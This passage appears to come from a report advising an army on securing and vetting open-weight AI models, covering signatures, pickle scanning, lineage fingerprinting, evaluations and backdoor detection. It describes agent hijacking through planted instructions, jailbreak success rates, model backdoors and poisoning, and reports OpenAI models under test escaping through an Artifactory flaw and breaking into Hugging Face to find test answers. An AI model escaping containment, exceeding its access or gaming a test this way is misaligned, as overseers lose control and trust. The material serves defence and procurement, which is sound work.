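Here $f_i$ is a file, $H(f_i)$ is its hash, and $p_i$ is its path in the folder. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the manifest also records this path. The army recomputes the hashes, compares them with $m$, and checks the signature $\sigma$ with the public key. The check fails if someone has altered one piece of the weights or swapped two pieces.

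Signing only a model's weights leaves its templates, the text that software wraps around a user's request, unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these templates, which publishers often treat as ordinary code and change after signing the weights. Signing and checking the entire release stops the attack, but according to the paper, publishers on open model hubs rarely do this.

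The army must also know whose signature to expect. An impostor with a look-alike account can use their own key to sign a tampered model, and the signature will be valid for that key. The usual solution is a certificate, a statement by a trusted authority that a key belongs to a named organization.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets developers sign models without having to guard a key for years. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the developer or the training system proves its identity through an online account and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, where the company can find models that an insider signed without permission, but only if someone checks it. Anyone who takes over the account can also get a valid certificate.

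Some large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that users still have to check signatures by hand when they download a model. The paper describes a tool that checks the signature before a model starts running, which is safer than relying on an engineer to remember to do it.

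### Build attestations

A signature on a finished model shows who released it. To show how the model was made, the computer system that ran the job can sign a record of the job's inputs and outputs, called a build attestation. For the staff assistant's fine-tuning, the record would contain the hashes of the base model, the army's documents, the training program and the finished weights. If the system is trustworthy, the record proves that a job with those inputs produced those weights.

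The main framework for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which grades how far a buyer can trust them. Build level 1 requires that a record exist, level 2 that the build platform sign it, and level 3 that the platform also prevent the people running the job from forging it. The army should ask for level 3, because a record that the contractor's engineers can edit is little more reliable than their own assurance.

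### When the signed model is not the one in use

Many users run a quantized copy of a model, which the maker's signature does not cover because the copy's hash is different. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature does not prove that the copy came from the maker's weights. The most reliable check is to repeat the quantization from the maker's weights and compare the result's hash with the copy's.

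*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None recorded enough information to repeat the conversion to GGUF exactly. The records omitted the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, which can affect rounding and so change the file.

Liu and Tsai did, however, exactly reproduce seven of eight files from four repositories, using a computer with a standard x86 processor. The repositories disclosed their other inputs, but Liu and Tsai had to work out a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network. The contractor should therefore quantize the staff assistant itself from the signed weights and keep the settings and calibration data so that the army can repeat the process.

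The army should insist that the delivered files match the approved ones exactly. Liu and Tsai found that a small, targeted edit could pass a test that only checks whether two copies are nearly identical.

### Files that run code

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is the main danger among model files. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and an attacker can add a function call that steals or deletes data as soon as someone loads the file. *Beyond F1* (2026) notes that Python's documentation warns against loading untrusted pickle files.

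Safer formats, such as Safetensors and GGUF, store the weights in a fixed layout with no instructions to execute. A repository that uses them can still be unsafe, because it may also contain Python scripts that the model needs.

Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. The publishers of those 929 included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a well-known name does not guarantee a safe format.

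One defense is a restricted loader, which runs only approved operations but can also block harmless models. In its developers' evaluation, the restricted loader PickleBall failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 from YOLO, a family of object detectors that a contractor might well choose for the vehicle detector.

Scanners examine a file without loading it. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on files that Hugging Face had not successfully scanned and on a newly discovered attack that hides which function a file will call. Each scanner's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless files it wrongly flagged, out of those it managed to scan.

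| Scanner | Files it could scan | False alarms | Hidden-function attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.5% | 0% | Missed |
| PickleScan | 98.4% | 22.8% | Flagged |
| Fickling | 99.6% | 99.4% | Could not scan |

None of the three scanners could scan another set of malicious files, which were packaged so that model-loading software would find the code but a scanner would not. The army should therefore count an unscanned file as a failure, even if the scanner raised no alarm.

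False alarms are a security problem too, because staff who see hundreds of them may start to ignore real ones. Hugging Face, which uses PickleScan, had labeled 21 of the files in the study "unsafe", and Qin and colleagues count all 21 as harmless. Their own scanner, DITTO, tracks how a file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. But the researchers built both the scanner and the test, so DITTO may do worse on attacks they did not anticipate.

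The army can avoid most of this trouble for the staff assistant by refusing pickle files. If a necessary model exists only in that format, the contractor can convert it on an isolated computer and deliver the result. The converted file needs a new hash and signature.

### Names that change hands

A hosted model's address usually consists of an account name and a model name, which don't identify a fixed set of files. If a developer deletes or renames its account, someone else may be able to register the old name, as can happen with the expired domain names that some public datasets rely on. Software that still uses the address would then download whatever files the new owner posts there.

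The contents can also change without a change in who owns the account. The owner might correct a file without announcing it, or an attacker might alter one using a stolen access token, a code that lets software act for an account. TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* reports that Hugging Face once warned users that an intruder might have obtained secrets stored on its Spaces service.

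The security blog Hive Security lists warning signs that an account may be fake, such as a three-day-old repository with over 100,000 downloads, a description copied word for word from another organization, and unusual Python scripts. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a model is genuine.

The defense is to pin the version, which means requesting one exact revision by its identifier instead of the current one. A pinned download fails if the publisher deletes that revision, so the army should also keep a copy in an internal mirror, a server of its own where all its systems get their models. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a report on an industry meeting, lists as an open question whether companies need their own store or can rely on Hugging Face, but an army with a closed network needs its own store in either case.

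The mirror itself also needs protection. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product that stores and relays software packages, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). JFrog, which makes Artifactory, has fixed the flaw. The army should install such fixes quickly and keep its signing keys on a separate machine, so that someone who breaks into the mirror cannot sign replacement models.

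### Whether the Hugging Face breach altered any models

The models that escaped through Artifactory then broke into Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, apparently to find answers to the test. There is no public evidence that they altered any hosted model. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test. No other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected.

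The evidence comes mainly from the companies involved. OpenAI (2026) writes that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of what the models did on both companies' networks. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no unauthorized package does not show that the intruder lacked access to publish one.

A contractor that recorded a model's hashes before 9 July can download the same revision again and compare the hashes instead of relying on these accounts. A signature that the maker created on its own computers gives similar protection, even if the contractor first downloaded the model after the breach.

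### The staff assistant's route to a classified network

The contractor and the army could check the assistant's files in this order:

1. The contractor finds the maker's official account through the maker's own website. It records the exact revision and the signer it expects, and the army approves both.
2. It downloads that revision to an isolated computer without loading it.
3. It computes the hashes and verifies the signature. If the maker did not sign the model, the contractor asks the maker for the hashes directly and records the missing signature.
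4. It scans every file, rejects pickle, and reads any scripts that the model needs.
5. It fine-tunes and quantizes the model on a build system that signs an attestation for each job.
6. It signs the complete delivery, including templates and configuration files, and puts it in the army's mirror.
7. The army verifies the contractor's signature and moves the files across. Staff on the classified side compute the hashes again and compare them with a manifest that arrived separately.
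8. The classified system repeats the check whenever it loads the model and refuses to start if anything differs.

The classified network cannot connect to Sigstore's public log, so the army must copy the certificates or public keys it needs for the check onto that network. It could also use its own certificate authority or a private Sigstore service, both of which OMS supports.

A valid signature does not show that a version is current. An attacker could replace the current assistant with last year's version, which has a flaw that the contractor has since fixed, and last year's signature would still be valid. The classified system therefore needs a list of currently approved versions, and the army must remove old versions from it.

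If a hash does not match, the most likely cause is a damaged transfer. Staff should still keep the bad file and report it before downloading another copy, because it may be the only evidence of an attack.

The assistant could pass all eight steps and still have a backdoor. If an employee of the maker planted one during pretraining, the maker would have hashed the backdoored weights and signed them with a valid signature. The contractor's attestation would accurately record that it started from those weights. Repeating the quantization would not expose the backdoor either because, as Liu and Tsai point out, a faithful conversion of malicious weights reproduces the malicious result. The army would have proof that it was running exactly what the maker released, but it would have to test the model itself to look for the backdoor.

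## Vetting an open-weight model

Even when a model's files are intact and correctly signed, the contractor still has to decide whether the model is fit to use. The company that signed the files may not have done most of the training, so the contractor first traces the model's lineage. The contractor then tests the model's behavior, because a model with an acceptable lineage can still give slanted advice or be easy for an outsider to manipulate.

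### What developers disclose

Hugging Face has an optional field where a publisher can name the base model, but nobody verifies the entry. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research which found that more than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent. Well-known developers usually name a base model but reveal much less about data. NVIDIA's model card *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, which describes a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists both the collection and the labeling of the training data as "Undisclosed".

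American developers have repeatedly built on Chinese models. Cursor, an American maker of coding software, confirmed in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, after a user found Kimi's name in the software's traffic. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) lists OpenThinker3-7B, which comes from a largely American research project, among the derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. In June 2024, developers at Stanford withdrew Llama3-V, which Bin Adil and Aamir describe as substantially copied from the Chinese model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The American search company Perplexity openly presented its R1 1776 as a version of DeepSeek-R1 with the political censorship removed.

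### Comparing weights

If the army has the weights, it can compare them with those of possible ancestors. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of a neural network's hidden units, small calculations whose results feed the next layer. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and their order is arbitrary. An engineer can renumber them and move the matching weights along with them without changing the model's answers. Because training starts from random weights, two models that started separately would share an order only by chance, while a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order.

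The tester measures the similarity $\phi$ between the two sets of weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, then shuffles the units of the first model $T$ times and measures again after each shuffle $\pi_t$. Leaving aside ties, the result is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : \phi(\pi_t(\theta_1), \theta_2) \geq \phi(\theta_1, \theta_2)\}}{T + 1}$$

where $\#$ counts the shuffles that match the second model at least as well as the original order does. For unrelated models, the original order is no better than a random one, and $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If none of 999 shuffles does as well as the original, $p$ is 0.001, which is strong evidence of a shared origin.

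Zhu and colleagues used faster versions of this test on 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2. The test found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the related models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens (pieces of words), more than a third of what Meta used to train Llama 2.

A supplier can defeat this test by shuffling the model's units before delivery. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a version that first works out which units in the two models correspond. It gave values near zero for every related pair they tried, even after they retrained whole layers from scratch. Unlike the original test's values, these are not exact probabilities.

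Weight comparison can also be fast. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes and reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model whose full download is about 15 gigabytes. It also works on quantized files. A quantized copy of the French model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 for similarity to its parent and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape. In a trial on 15 real models with documented parents, the tool identified all 13 true parent-child pairs and raised no false alarm on 107 unrelated pairs. The trial was small, and the tool's own developers ran it. A tool that wrongly flags nearly 3% of unrelated pairs would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarm on 107 of them.

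A similarity score means little until the tester knows how similar unrelated models are. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and those of Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over the number for days before anyone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* adds that such statistics are less stable for smaller models, which have fewer weights to average over.

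Some newer methods separate derivatives from independent models much more clearly. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compared Llama-2-7B with three known derivatives, which scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336, and with seven independent models of identical design, which all scored below 0.00005. Because a real derivative can score as low as 0.336, a buyer should not treat only very high scores as a match.

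Comparing weights cannot identify a distilled model's teacher, the model whose answers it was trained on. Zhu and colleagues define a model trained from scratch on another's answers as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation invisible to weight tests. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its fingerprint stays stable under "distillation-related modifications". These claims are compatible if, as is common, the distilled model started from another model's weights. A weight test would then find the model that supplied the weights but not the teacher, so for DeepSeek's distilled versions of Llama it would point to Meta rather than DeepSeek.

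### Comparing answers

Some suppliers offer a model only as a service, or refuse to hand over its weights before a contract. The army then has to compare answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same $T$ random prompts to a suspect model $g$ and a possible parent $f$, and compute how often the two choose the same next token:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left(f(x^{j}) = g(x^{j})\right)$$

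The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the models agree on prompt $x^j$ and 0 otherwise. The test repeats this comparison with unrelated control models and reports a match only if $f$ agrees with $g$ significantly more often than every control does. On more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80 to 90% of the true matches. The largest of these models had 4 billion weights, far fewer than a leading language model has.

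*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead. It selects 40 questions to which the possible parent consistently gives the same wrong answer, and one that an unrelated model rarely picks. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common origin than shared correct answers. Across 770 pairs of models, the method identified 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones.

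Four older methods caught between 7% and 19% at the same setting. One was Nikolić and colleagues' test, and another came from *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), which had claimed high detection with "near-zero false positives" on around 700 models. Much of the difference arose because many of the suspect models received chat-style prompts and their possible parents did not. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model plain prompts, the best older method caught 81.6% and theirs caught 89.8%. A buyer should therefore try any such test on models of known parentage, in the format the supplier uses, before relying on it.

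None of these figures covers a supplier who tries to cheat. Zhang and colleagues drew their questions mainly from one public set and point out that a supplier could change a model's answers to such questions. An army could reduce this risk by writing its own questions and keeping them secret.

The risk of a false match also grows with the number of comparisons. If the army checks the staff assistant's base model against 100 unrelated models, and each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is about 63%. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that controls this error across the whole set of candidates.

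Developers of these tools worry most about false accusations, so Bin Adil and Aamir's tool makes no firm finding unless the estimated probability is at least 90%. But a military buyer could break the law by failing to detect that a model derives from DeepSeek, while a false alarm leads only to a few days of questions. The army should ask the supplier for training records whenever a result suggests such a link, but should not reject a bidder based on a test score alone.

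Most of this work concerns language models, so the vehicle detector's vision model needs other tests. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier methods for classifiers, which use images near the boundary between two answers and check whether the two models being compared give the same answer.

### Capability

The most detailed public tests of Chinese open-weight models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI evaluation center. For its reports on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI ran the weights on cloud servers it set up itself, so the results apply better to an army's own installation than tests of a Chinese website would. The table gives the main findings of five reports, including one CAISI wrote with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

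| Model and date of report | Capability | Hijacking of agents | Political slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1 | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions | Four times as many misleading party narratives as US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Not reported | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
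| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months behind the best US models | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | No public attack succeeded | Not reported |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cyber only: 32% on an exploit-writing test, against 24% for GLM-5.2 | Not reported | Not reported |

CAISI combines scores from many tests with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model solves the task is

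$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, so the odds that GPT-5.5 solves a given task are about 14 times as high.

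The same report shows why a buyer should not rely on a developer's own scores. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro scored about the same as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which were fixed in advance and included some that outsiders can't see, it scored closer to GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. For the staff assistant, the army could write a private test from its own reports and regulations.

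### Hijacking

An AI agent is a model that can use tools such as email or a file system. CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone puts malicious instructions into data that the agent will read. If the staff assistant summarizes captured documents or intercepted messages, an enemy can plant instructions in them, even if the assistant runs on a network with no outside connection.

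In CAISI's simulations, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and copied out users' passwords. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, in which testers hid instructions for four harmful tasks. They tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model, picked the most effective one for each task and hiding place, and tested it on new examples. GLM-5.2 never carried out the attacker's task in this test. CAISI then used software that keeps searching for new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

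CAISI ran the American models with the extra filters their makers put around them and the Chinese models without added filters, as a user would run them after downloading, so the results don't compare the weights alone. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between two finished products. An army that adds its own filters to an open-weight model should repeat the test on the complete system.

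CAISI also found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for American models. This matters less for the staff assistant, whose users are the army's own officers, than for a public chatbot.

### Political slant

In its political test, CAISI asks models about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line and counts how many of the party's points appear in the answers. The DeepSeek evaluation used 190 questions, according to iHLS, an Israeli security news site. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 repeated misleading party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. CAISI used a larger set of questions for Kimi K2 Thinking, so its figures of 26% and 7% do not show that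 Kimi is more slanted than V3.1.

Other researchers disagree about how much the prompt's language matters. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, describes an audit in which DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate, but several Russian answers endorsed Kremlin claims. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that the DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen chatbots, given over 100 prompts, censored answers almost identically in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. Those chatbots were online services, which can filter answers separately from the model, and that may explain the difference. The army should test the downloaded weights in every language its staff will use.

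Slanted military advice may harm a headquarters more than a false answer about Chinese history. *Hawkish AI?*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that DeepSeek-V3 tended toward hawkish, escalatory recommendations in foreign policy scenarios. V3 is now an old model. CSIS had also found notable variation among seven earlier models, six of them American or European, so an army should test any model this way, whatever its country of origin.

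The Commerce Department has an interest in these results. When CAISI released its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates". CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, which is some evidence that CAISI reports results that don't suit that message.

### Bias or backdoor

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published a study of code written by DeepSeek-R1, which the company ran from downloaded weights. CrowdStrike gave the model programming tasks and varied irrelevant details, such as who would use the program. When the prompts contained no politically sensitive details, 19% of the answers had security flaws. The figure was 27.2% when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement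 that China bans.

CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, and it published the study on its own website without peer review. It tried many phrases, and the largest of many noisy results tends to overstate the true effect. R1 dates from January 2025, and the study does not show whether later DeepSeek models behave the same way. The test is still worth repeating on any Chinese model that will write code for an army, since it needs only a set of programming tasks and a flaw scanner.

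CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had planned the effect, even though a phrase that makes code less secure looks like a trigger. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had also given it bad associations with certain words, which affected unrelated work. The numbers fit that explanation, because the Tibet detail added only about 8 flawed programs per 100, while laboratory backdoors usually work on most triggered inputs.

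The army could look for further evidence with four tests:

- Reword the phrase and translate it. A learned bias should spread to related subjects, such as other regions with separatist movements. A backdoor may need one exact phrase.
- Give the same tasks to models from other makers. If they also write worse code for some users, the cause may lie in ordinary web text.
- Compare the maker's base model with its finished version. If only the finished version has the fault, it came from the later training, and the maker's records of that stage are the ones to request.
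- Examine how harmful the change is. Random sloppiness suggests a bias, while the same exploitable flaw every time suggests a plan.

None of these tests can prove intent. A skilled attacker could design a backdoor to resemble a bias by making it work only some of the time and respond to a whole subject. The tests also require a suspicious phrase to start from, and the specialized detectors that search for unknown triggers have limits too. An army often does not need to determine intent, because a model that writes weaker code for some users is unsuitable for military software either way.

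### Cleaned-up derivatives

A supplier may offer a version of a Chinese model with the censorship or other faults trained out, but research on subliminal learning gives a reason for caution. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the lists that met a strict numbers-only format. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and over 60% of the time afterward. Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The effect mostly disappeared when the model that wrote the lists and the model trained on them came from different base models.

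A short calculation shows why the shared base matters. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the answers to some set of prompts shift when the weights change. The teacher's answers shift by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small training step to copy those answers, its own weights change by

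$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The product can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. A student with a different starting point has a different matrix in place of $J^{\top}$, and the guarantee is gone.

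A buyer cannot rule out inherited bias just by reading the training data. Suppose a contractor uses a Qwen model to write 50,000 practice summaries, deletes every one that mentions politics, and trains a second Qwen model on the rest. The second model could still pick up the first one's slant. A Mistral model trained on the same summaries is unlikely to pick up that hidden slant, though it can still learn any bias visible in the text. The AI-BOM should therefore name both the model that wrote any synthetic data and the base of the model trained on it.

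R1 1776 is a simpler case, since Perplexity started from DeepSeek's own weights. Retraining those weights can fix the faults Perplexity tested for but leave others in place. The subliminal learning experiments used simple traits, so they don't show how well a backdoor with a rare trigger would pass to a student model. A buyer should test a cleaned-up model as thoroughly as the original.

### American and European alternatives

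A buyer who wants to avoid these problems can choose from several non-Chinese model families. American ones include OpenAI's gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi. Federal News Network names Reflection, an American startup, as the Pentagon's expected source of open-weight models. Mistral is the best-known European maker. The American institute Ai2 publishes the training data of its OLMo models as well as the weights, so buyers can search that data for poisoning.

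However, the strongest open-weight models in mid-2026 were Chinese. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model from any country at its release in June, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3 ahead of it on cyber tasks a month later. CAISI's results for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025, give some idea of the difference. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

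| Test | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 42.6 | 56.2 | 75.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.2 | 83.8 | 91.4 |
| School mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 82.3 | 93.1 | 97.8 |

The comparison with GLM-5.2 puts gpt-oss at a disadvantage because gpt-oss is ten months older. CAISI's 2026 results tables for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro include no American open-weight model. Kimi K2 Thinking came out only three months after gpt-oss and beat it on all three tests, though gpt-oss scored higher on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises (49.5% to 40.0%).

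The best open models are also catching up with closed ones. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), UK AISI found that on cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Both models are Chinese, so a buyer who excludes Chinese models faces a wider gap.

How much the gap matters depends on the job. Summarizing reports and looking up regulations are much easier than the tasks on which the Chinese models lead, and the army's private test may show that an American or French model is good enough. If neither is, the army can use a closed American model on a classified network, but it would then depend on that model's maker.

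### Whether open weights are safer

The technology researcher Roslyn Layton argues in Federal News Network that open weights let the government test for bias and enforce rules of engagement, while with closed systems the military may use tools "it doesn't fully understand". Several checks in this section require the weights, including the most reliable lineage tests. A military that holds the weights can also decline an update it distrusts, which would largely address concerns like the Pentagon's about future versions of Claude.

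A backdoor can survive inspection of the weights, and open weights also make safeguards easier to remove. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can get around its refusals, even when those refusals resist clever prompts. An army may welcome this if the model refuses lawful military tasks, but an insider with access to the files could also remove the safeguards to misuse the model.

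The stronger objection is that no one is accountable for the model. Licenses for free models usually disclaim any warranty. If a researcher finds a serious flaw in Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot has no duty to warn the army, fix the model or explain what was in the training data. The maker of a closed model can accept all three duties in a contract, and the army can withhold payment if the maker doesn't fulfill them.

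An army can get much of both benefits from a maker that publishes its weights and signs a contract for them, as NVIDIA's agreement with the Pentagon shows. Such a model would be the best choice for the staff assistant if it passes the army's own tests. If the maker of a free model has signed no contract, the contractor is the only company the army can hold responsible. The contractor should then be able to show that it has the staff to investigate faults in a model it did not train.

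## Testing trained models for hidden backdoors

An army that holds a model's weights can search them for a backdoor without seeing the training data. The largest public trial of such searches is IARPA's TrojAI program. Research teams began work in 2020, and Reese and colleagues completed the final report in January 2026. The best detectors were usually right about small models when they had already seen similar backdoors. They did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of model, and the program produced only limited evidence on large language models.

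### How TrojAI tested detectors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the program in rounds. For each round, it trained a set of models on one task, such as recognizing traffic signs, and planted backdoors in about half of them. It made 19,264 models in all, the largest with 9 billion weights.

The teams received some of these models, labeled to show which had backdoors, built a detector, and sent it to NIST as a sealed software package. NIST ran the package on a second set of models the teams had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet. In most rounds it also held back a third set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the second set through repeated submissions. Nobody could inspect the hidden models by hand, so the scores measure what the software can do by itself.

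NIST had to train the clean models just as carefully, because a badly trained model makes errors that look like the work of a backdoor. An attacker can also fool many well-trained, clean image classifiers with a patch designed after training, called an adversarial example. NIST therefore trained its models to be accurate and to resist such patches, but false alarms remained a major problem throughout the program.

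Each detector reported a probability $p_i$ that model $i$ had a backdoor. NIST first scored these answers by cross-entropy:

$$CE = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and a lower score is better. Answering 0.5 for every model gives a score of 0.69. A single confident error raises the score sharply, so teams spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities instead of finding more backdoors.

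NIST later switched to the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But AUC only measures ranking, and a buyer with one model needs a cutoff score to decide whether to treat it as backdoored. In a round on network traffic classifiers, one detector ranked models better than chance, with an AUC of 0.72, but its cross-entropy of 0.97 was worse than if it had given every model a 0.5 probability of being backdoored.

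### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's numbers without running the model. The simplest version in the program works on classifiers with a backdoor that sends every image to one target class. The last layer of such a network has a row of weights for each class. The target class has to accept any image that contains the trigger, so its row tends to collect unusually large positive weights. The tester adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, a standard check for a single outlier:

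$$s_c = \sum_j W_{cj}, \qquad Q = \frac{s_{\text{largest}} - s_{\text{second}}}{s_{\text{largest}} - s_{\text{smallest}}}$$

Suppose a classifier for five types of vehicle has row sums of 4.1, 4.3, 4.4, 4.6 and 9.8. Then $Q$ is 5.2/5.7, or 0.91, well above the 0.71 that the test usually requires for five values. The tester would suspect a backdoor that makes the classifier mistake other vehicles for the fifth type.

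Many backdoors affect only one class and leave a fainter mark. To detect these, the teams trained a second program on models they knew to be clean or backdoored. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger. It uses a model's weights as measurements, keeps about 1,000 that best separate clean models from backdoored ones, and fits a formula that converts them into a probability that the model is backdoored.

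The lineage tests exploit the arbitrary order of a network's hidden units, but that order is a problem here because the thousandth weight in one network may have nothing to do with the thousandth in another. Sorting the weights in each block by size removes the problem. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small networks that recognize handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on a group of traffic-sign models. Sorting lowered the AUC for models fine-tuned from a common base, whose units already matched. For one design, it fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

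A tester who knows which base model was used can subtract its weights and examine only what fine-tuning changed. This is a good way to check the contractor's work on the vehicle detector, but it would miss a backdoor already in the base model, because the subtraction would remove it.

Weight analysis is fast once the tester has a trained detector, but training one is harder because it requires a collection of clean and backdoored models similar to the suspect model. In the program's experiments, accuracy also fell as models grew, since a large network has more spare capacity across which to spread a backdoor. The detector gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor, so even when that probability is high, the army has no trigger to show the contractor.

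### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backward from the model's behavior to find an input pattern that could be the trigger. For an image classifier, the tester assumes that the trigger is a patch and looks for the smallest one that turns ordinary images into a chosen target class $t$. In the notation used earlier for training, the standard form of the problem is

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\Big(F_{\Theta}\big((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot\delta\big),\, t\Big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

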